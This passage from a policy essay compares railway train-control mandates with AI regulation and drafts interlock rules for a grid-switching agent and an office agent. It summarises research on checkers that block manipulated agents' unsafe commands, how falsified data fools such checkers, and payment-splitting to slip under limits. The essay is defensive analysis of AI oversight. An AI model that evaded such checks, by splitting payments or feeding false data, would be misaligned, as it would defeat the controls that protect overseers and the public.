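On punctuality alone, the older programme was no worse than PTC. Many railways finished their first division about a year and a half late on a timetable of two and a half years, while PTC was five years late on a timetable of just over seven. Congress also set the 2015 conditions at a favourable time, when freight railroads had already fully or partly equipped more than 13,000 locomotives. If it had made complete hardware a condition of more time in 2013, a deadline only a year or two away would have been as impossible to meet as the original one. The milestones and reports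 would have worked earlier, though, and might have shown sooner which railroads needed help.

### Europe moves its date

The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament (2026) approved a postponement on 16 June, and the European Union published it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original date. Systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, lending and electricity supply, now have until 2 December 2027, an extension of 16 months. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, an extension of one year.

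According to the announcement of the deal between the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, the delay would allow time for the standards and other support needed to make the rules clear. The standards were already late. Unclear rules are expensive to follow, and a small company may spend money on the wrong thing. Late standards are a better excuse than the railways had in 1924, because the Interstate Commerce Commission had published its specification with its order. But a company could comply with the Act without the standards, though with less certainty and probably higher legal bills.

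*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out that the regulation postponing the deadlines withdrew no duty already in force. It also added two prohibitions, on AI tools that make fake nude images of people and on AI-made child sexual abuse material, both with a start date of 2 December 2026. Digital-rights groups criticised the wider package, which included the postponement, as a retreat from protections that Europe had already agreed. That description is too broad for this regulation, but people who apply for a job or a loan have still lost 16 months of the protection that the Act promised them.

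The new dates apply to every provider, including those that have done nothing to prepare. The European Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, would have started the duties some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for. The proposal would not have required providers to show progress in return for the extra time either, because its condition concerned the Commission's own preparations.

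A blanket extension was hard to avoid. The American regulator struggled to keep track of about 40 railroads, and the AI Act covers many thousands of providers and deployers. Setting individual schedules for all of them would have overwhelmed any authority. Separate decisions for each company would also achieve little when they all need the same missing standard.

Legislators could still have asked for something in return for the extension. A provider can list its high-risk systems, record what they do and install a stop function before the standard is finished. These duties could have started in August 2026, and the harder ones later. Some companies would then have had to alter their logs to match the standard, but the cost would have been modest. The authorities would by now know roughly how many systems they will have to supervise. Individual plans with milestones would also have been practical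 for the few systems that control gas, water or electricity.

The late decision was unfair to companies that had prepared. For several months, providers had to plan for a duty that might not take effect in August 2026. Those that had paid to comply early gained little over competitors that had bet on a delay. Both groups will remember this as December 2027 approaches, and some providers will bet on another delay.

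### Colorado's two postponements

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect on 1 February 2026. They could not agree on changes, and in August 2025 they moved the date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027.

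The second change was more than a delay, because the original duties never took effect. By contrast, Congress changed the date for PTC but kept its four required functions, so the money a railroad had spent on them by 2015 was still useful in 2020. A Colorado company that had built a full risk-management programme by early 2026 may have built more than the new law requires. A legislature that uses each extension to reopen the substance of a law encourages companies to spend on lobbying before compliance, though there can be good reasons to amend a badly drafted law before it takes effect.

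### Twelve years and a few months

PTC took just over 12 years from statute to completion. AI developers work much faster. In 2026, Anthropic took about two months to go from a restricted release of one class of model to general sale. A company could replace its model several times during Europe's 16-month postponement.

PTC was still useful despite its slow timetable because the dangers it addressed had changed little. In 2020 trains were about as heavy as in 2008, drivers still missed red signals, and the four kinds of accident named in the Act were the same. A classifier designed for the models of 2026, by contrast, might be useless by 2038, and perhaps by 2028. Opponents of early regulation therefore argue that legislators should wait until the technology settles, but nobody can say when that will be. The railways also asked for time to perfect their devices, and they did not install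 train control widely once the Commission left them alone.

How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on what it regulates. A pressure limiter or a payment limit works with any model, so a rule requiring one could last through many generations of models. Rules about classifiers would go out of date sooner, so the regulator would need to be able to revise the tests every few months.

The time needed to install a control varies as well. A bank can use one software update to add a payment limit for every agent that uses its service. A gas company has to send engineers to each site, and perhaps wait for summer to shut a main down. It might reasonably need two years, but hardly the 12 that railroads took, since they had to equip other companies' locomotives and put up thousands of antennas. One deadline for all high-risk systems would be either too generous to the bank or too strict for the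 gas company.

Delay does more harm with AI than it did with the railways because the number of AI systems is growing. The American rail network was about the same size in 2020 as in 2008, so the extension left roughly the same track unprotected for longer. If 1,000 AI systems of some kind are in service on the original date and the number doubles every year, there will be about 2,500 after 16 months. If the number doubles every six months, there will be more than 6,000. Because the AI Act mostly exempts systems already in use when its duties begin, many of these may never have to comply.

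AI systems can change quickly, so an extension should cover only the system as the regulator examined it. When a railroad got two more years, the regulator knew that the same trains would be running on the same track in the meantime. A provider that gets two years for an AI controller may be running a different model with new powers by the end. If the provider replaces the model, or lets it operate equipment that it could not operate before, the extension should lapse until the provider applies again. That would slow some harmless updates, but it would also give the provider a reason to finish the interlock, because it could then change the model without asking for more time.

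## A legal interlock requirement worked through for two AI systems

Railway experience is much more useful for some AI systems than for others. Two invented examples show the range: an agent that sends switching commands on an electricity network, and a general office agent that can send email, write code and make payments. Their figures and the draft rules are illustrative. Legislators could build on existing rules in aviation, electricity and manufacturing for separate equipment that restrains something nobody fully trusts.

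### Checkers that already exist

Aircraft regulators normally want evidence that a developer built each piece of flight software by a rigorous process, and that evidence is hard to produce for machine learning. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), written mainly for drones, offers another route called run-time assurance. The developer leaves the AI function uncertified and surrounds it with simpler parts that do meet the usual requirements. If a safety monitor detects that the aircraft has crossed a threshold, a switch transfers control from the AI to a recovery function, such as a basic autopilot. The threshold lies inside the true limit to leave time for the recovery, much as ETCS starts braking before the stopping point.

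Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, engineers who worked on the revision, write in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor and the recovery function need the same level of assurance that the AI function would have needed without them. The aircraft may not operate in a situation unless both a monitor and a recovery function cover it. In return, the developer can upgrade the AI after certification with little change to the approval. That would suit AI companies, which replace their models far more often than aircraft makers replace an autopilot.

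The standard's first worked example is a ground collision system like the one on American F-16 fighters, in which the uncertified component is the pilot. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, puts the totals at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Defence Blog notes that pilots can override the system.

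*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer system on a modified F-16. The system gradually blends the pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit. It kept the aircraft within its limits in all 14 tests, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. This is encouraging, but a system that failed one test in ten would still have about a 23 per cent chance of passing all 14.

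The North American electricity grid has binding rules for remedial action schemes, automatic equipment that might, for example, disconnect a generator when a major line fails. NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards, requires the owner to submit the design before putting a scheme into service or changing how it works (*Remedial Action Schemes*, 2023). The reviewer normally has four months to respond, and the owner must resolve any reliability problem before getting approval. Each time the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner must help to analyse what happened within 120 days. The owner must also take part in a functional test at least every six years, or every 12 for schemes that could do little damage. These rules are close to a ready-made approval system for an AI interlock, but they apply to the protective equipment, not to whoever sends ordinary commands.

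Factories have long used interlocks. European machinery law requires many guards around dangerous moving parts to keep the machine from starting while the guard is open, and to stop it if someone opens the guard. Under ISO 14119, the international standard for these devices, designers should also consider why a worker might want to bypass one. If a guard adds 20 minutes to every cleaning shift, somebody will probably tape down the switch. An AI law could similarly require companies to record which legitimate tasks an interlock obstructs.

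### An agent on an electricity network

The first example is plausible. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model trained to propose which lines to open when utilities cut power to reduce wildfire risk. That model was meant to assist operators, whereas the agent in the example sends commands itself. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares agents, including some whose independent checks are only partial, implicit or missing.

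Suppose a power line with a limit of 400 MW is carrying 310 MW. The agent proposes to open a neighbouring line for maintenance, which would push another 120 MW onto the first. A separate checker receives the command, reads the present flows, predicts the new ones and compares them with the limit. The first line would carry 430 MW, so the checker blocks the command and reports the reason to the control room. The agent cannot operate the switch any other way. The comparison is simple, but predicting the 120 MW requires a model of the whole network, because power spreads over every available path.

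*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a checker of this kind, built for a small simulated network. In 500 trials, a program imitating a manipulated agent proposed 421 unsafe commands. The checker released none of them, while a filter that looked for suspicious wording let 210 through. A typical check took less than a fifth of a millisecond, so delay should not be a serious objection, at least on a small network.

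The zero is less impressive than it looks, as Rafy acknowledges, because the same network model determined both which commands counted as unsafe and which were released. When the true line limits were 20 per cent lower than those in the model, the checker accepted about 30 per cent of the unsafe commands. If the line in the example could carry only 320 MW, the checker would still allow a command that raised its load by 60 MW to 370 MW. The ETCS computer at Talerddig made the same kind of error when it assumed better grip than the train had.

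A second error, harder to see, is to let the checker rely only on the agent's data, because faulty data can then mislead both. In simulations with falsified data in Xia's *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), such a checker approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with about 3 per cent for one that also used independent meter readings. Adding a second copy of the same checker would not help much. *GURU* (2026) notes that in nuclear plants identical copies of a program share the same faults, and that the established defence is to use different designs. A law should therefore require the checker to have some measurements of its own, such as readings from a separate meter on each critical line.

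The rule should forbid commands that create or worsen an overload, rather than every command that leaves a line above its limit. If a line with a 400 MW limit is already carrying 450 MW, a checker that refuses every result above 400 MW would block a command that reduces the load to 420 MW.

| Subject | Draft rule for the network agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The agent must be unable to create or worsen an overload, or to cut off a hospital or other listed supply | Railways support listing events; this list is judgement |
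| Systems covered | AI that can operate switches serving more than 10,000 customers without a person sending each command | Judgement |
| Who installs | The network owner, whoever supplies the agent | Railways: the host is responsible |
| Who approves | The grid regulator, before first use and after any change to the checker | Railways and existing grid rules |
| Override and isolation | The agent has no override. With the checker off, it may only draft commands for an engineer | Railways support reduced operation; the ban is judgement |
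| Reporting | Monthly counts of refusals, of refused commands that engineers then sent, and of hours with the checker off; analysis of each failure within 120 days | Railways for the counts, grid rules for the 120 days |
| First deadline | 12 months after the law passes for new agents, 24 months for existing ones | Judgement |
| Extension | Up to 12 months, if the owner has installed the checker, trained staff and begun using it on part of the network; ends if the agent gets a new model or new powers | Railways for the conditions; the early end is judgement |

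The override rule can be stricter than on a train because the checker restricts the AI system, not the engineers. ATP restricts the driver, who needs some way to override it when it is wrong. The engineers can send a refused command themselves under the rules they already follow. They may start doing this out of habit, as drivers did with the AWS button, so the monthly report should count those cases.

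Storms need separate limits. Many lines can carry more than their normal limit for a short time without damage. If this line can carry 440 MW for 15 minutes, an engineer could select that limit and the checker would allow the 430 MW command, provided there was a plan to reduce the flow within that time. The regulator should approve such emergency limits in advance so that nobody has to switch off the checker during a storm.

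Refusing a command leaves the network as it was, which is not always safe. The aviation rule about coverage should apply here, so that the agent operates only when an engineer is available to take over within, say, five minutes. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, warns that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. That is at least a good reason not to use a language model as the checker, and some readers will take it as a reason to ban the agent altogether.

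### A general office agent

The second agent answers email, changes software and pays invoices for a medium-sized company. Three of its hazards can be stated as limits:

- It may pay up to £500 at a time and £2,000 a day, and only to suppliers whose bank details a person has confirmed.
- It may not permanently delete anything. Deleted files go to a store that it cannot reach, and stay there for 30 days.
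- It may not create accounts or give anyone, including itself, more access.

The limits work better together. If a fraudster sends a £1,800 invoice, the agent could split it into four payments of £450, and all four would stay within both money limits, but the rule about confirmed suppliers would stop them.

No such limit would catch an email that promises a customer a refund the company does not owe, or a software change that passes every test but leaves a security hole. The company can cap the number of outside recipients and have a second person deploy new code. These rules limit the scale of a mistake, but somebody still has to judge the content. If the agent takes 400 actions on an ordinary day, including 12 payments, three deletions and one access request, the firm limits apply to only those 16 actions, or 4 per cent. Those may well be the most damaging, but a customer who hears that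 the agent complies with an interlock law could easily assume that the other 96 per cent are safe too.

Researchers are extending what such limits can cover. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of actions. Such a rule could make an agent confirm bank details before it pays. Agent-C followed every rule in the paper's tests. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that tracks how one event depends on another, even across several agents. A company might use it to stop an agent from emailing text that a second agent had copied from a confidential file.

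Someone still has to write the rules, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that hand-written rules cannot cover the full breadth of real policies. It proposes having a language model translate policy documents into enforceable code. On a medical benchmark, this code covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules did. But if the model mistranslates a policy, the software will consistently enforce the error.

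Interlocks need not make an agent less useful. In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) checked an agent's plan against the rules before it started and used the plan to guide the agent after an action was blocked. Their agent completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternatives, with no policy violations. One reason blocking can help is that a wrong action may silently corrupt the records the agent needs to finish its task (*Reason Less, Verify More*, 2026). These results come from benchmarks with clear written policies, which few offices have, but they suggest that AI controls may avoid the loss of capacity that cautious braking curves cause on a busy railway.

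| Subject | Draft rule for the office agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The agent must be unable to exceed its payment limits, permanently delete records or widen access | Railways support listing events; this list is judgement |
| Systems covered | Agents that handle other people's money, or personal records of more than 1,000 people | Judgement |
| Who installs | The owner of each tool supplies the limit, and the deployer sets the figure | Railways: host and tenant |
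| Who approves | The regulator approves each checking product once; deployers declare their settings and inspectors check a sample | Railways for type approval; sampling is judgement |
| Override and isolation | A second person may approve one payment above the limit; with a control off, the agent loses that tool | Railways, adapted |
| Reporting | Deployers report harm to outsiders, and any bypass of a limit, within 15 days; tool owners publish yearly counts of blocked actions | Existing AI laws for the 15 days; the rest is judgement |
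| First deadline | Six months for payment limits, 12 months for the others | Judgement |
| Extension | None. Until a limit is ready, the agent works without that tool | Aviation; the railways did the opposite |

The rule covers only agents that can harm outsiders, because a company already has a reason to limit an agent that could lose the company's own money but has less reason to protect a client's records.

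Refusing all extensions would have been unrealistic for American railroads in 2015, because the railroads would have had to stop trains. An office can usually have a person delete the files or send the payment instead of the AI system for a few more months, which is inconvenient but doesn't cut off anyone's water supply.

Even so, the case for a mandate is much weaker for the office agent than for the network agent. One command from the network agent could affect thousands of people who never chose to rely on it. There could be millions of office agents, most of their mistakes would be small, and the limits would not prevent many of the serious ones. Legislators could get much of the benefit by requiring banks, email services and storage companies to offer limits for agents and switch them on by default.

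### Alternatives to a mandate

Some people would prefer to make companies liable for the harm their agents cause and let them choose the precautions. The best argument for liability is that a company knows its own system and can choose the cheapest effective safeguard, including one that no legislator has thought of. Liability also covers the misleading email and the faulty code. Europe's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so contracts and other law would still govern many of the office agent's mistakes.

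Liability works less well when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Pacific Gas and Electric, California's largest electricity company, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of wildfire claims that it thought could exceed $30 billion. American railroads were liable for collisions while PTC was voluntary, and they did not install it across the network. That may not show that liability failed, though, because Congress had capped passengers' damages from a single accident at $200 million since 1997. PTC also cost about 20 times its estimated safety benefit, so even a company that faced the full cost of its accidents might have declined to buy it.

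Insurers can turn a distant threat of liability into a condition that applies today. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after a boiler explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed an estimated 1,700 or more people. It inspected the boilers it insured. An insurer has its own money at stake and can revise its conditions every year, which is faster than most regulators can revise their rules. But it needs a record of claims to set a price. Office agents will probably produce that record soon, whereas a network failure may be so rare and so large that insurers exclude it from coverage.

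Practising engineers write voluntary standards and can correct them quickly. ASTM, for example, published its revision of F3269 four years after the first edition. Companies may also follow a standard more willingly if they helped to write it. North American electricity companies relied on voluntary reliability standards until a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people. Congress made such standards enforceable two years later. Voluntary standards can help prepare for a law, as the railways' 1999 report on PTC did, but the companies that most need them may ignore them.

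Under a licensing system, the government would approve the company, the staff or the model before an agent could do certain work. A licence can take account of competence and judgement, which an interlock cannot measure, and the regulator can withdraw it. Congress began licensing steamboat pilots and engineers in 1852. But train drivers also have to qualify, and some still pass red signals. A licence for a particular model would soon be out of date unless the regulator examined each new version. For the network agent, licensing the operator would be a sensible addition to the interlock, particularly to make sure someone can take over.

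### Could a fixed duty freeze poor designs?

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the usual warning. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, it required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and set a speed limit of 4 mph, or 2 mph in towns. Parliament had traction engines of up to 14 tons in mind, but the law applied equally to the light motor cars that came later. Parliament did not repeal the flag requirement until 1896. Critics have blamed the law for Britain's late start in car manufacturing, although the note does not prove this.

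Lawmakers could make the same mistake with an interlock law. A power line can carry more on a cold, windy day because the air cools it. If the law required checkers to use one fixed limit for each line, the checker would refuse the 430 MW command even on a day when the line could safely carry 460 MW. The law would prohibit a better checker that adjusted the limit for the weather.

Legislators can avoid this by defining what the control must do and leaving the choice of device open. The PTC law did so by listing four kinds of accident that a system must prevent, and the engineers who revised F3269 rewrote its requirements in terms of performance so that several designs could comply. The draft rules above similarly state what an agent must be unable to do, so a network owner could use a fixed limit, a weather-based limit or a method not yet invented.

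But a function can be worded so loosely that it requires almost nothing. The American Steamboat Act of 1838 called for "suitable" lifeboats and let each local inspector decide what that meant. The Henry Clay, which burned in 1852 with about 500 passengers aboard, had two lifeboats and had apparently passed inspection. Early standards for automatic protection on the electricity grid had a similar fault. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, recall that the federal energy regulator called several of these standards "fill in the blank" and ruled them unenforceable.

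A function therefore needs a test that an inspector can apply. For the network agent, the regulator might send the checker 10,000 commands, including some with false measurements and outdated line limits, and set a maximum number of unsafe commands that it may release. This brings back part of the original problem, because whoever writes the test will base it on existing designs, and suppliers will build to pass it. The regulator would have to revise the test regularly, perhaps every year, and would need engineers who could tell when a new design needed a different test.

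The list of functions can also become outdated. An agent that never overloads a line could still wear out a switch by opening and closing it hundreds of times a day. The regulator could add a rule against that fairly quickly if the law gave it the power. For the misleading email, nobody has yet written a function precise enough to test, so legislators would have to rely on liability or licensing instead.
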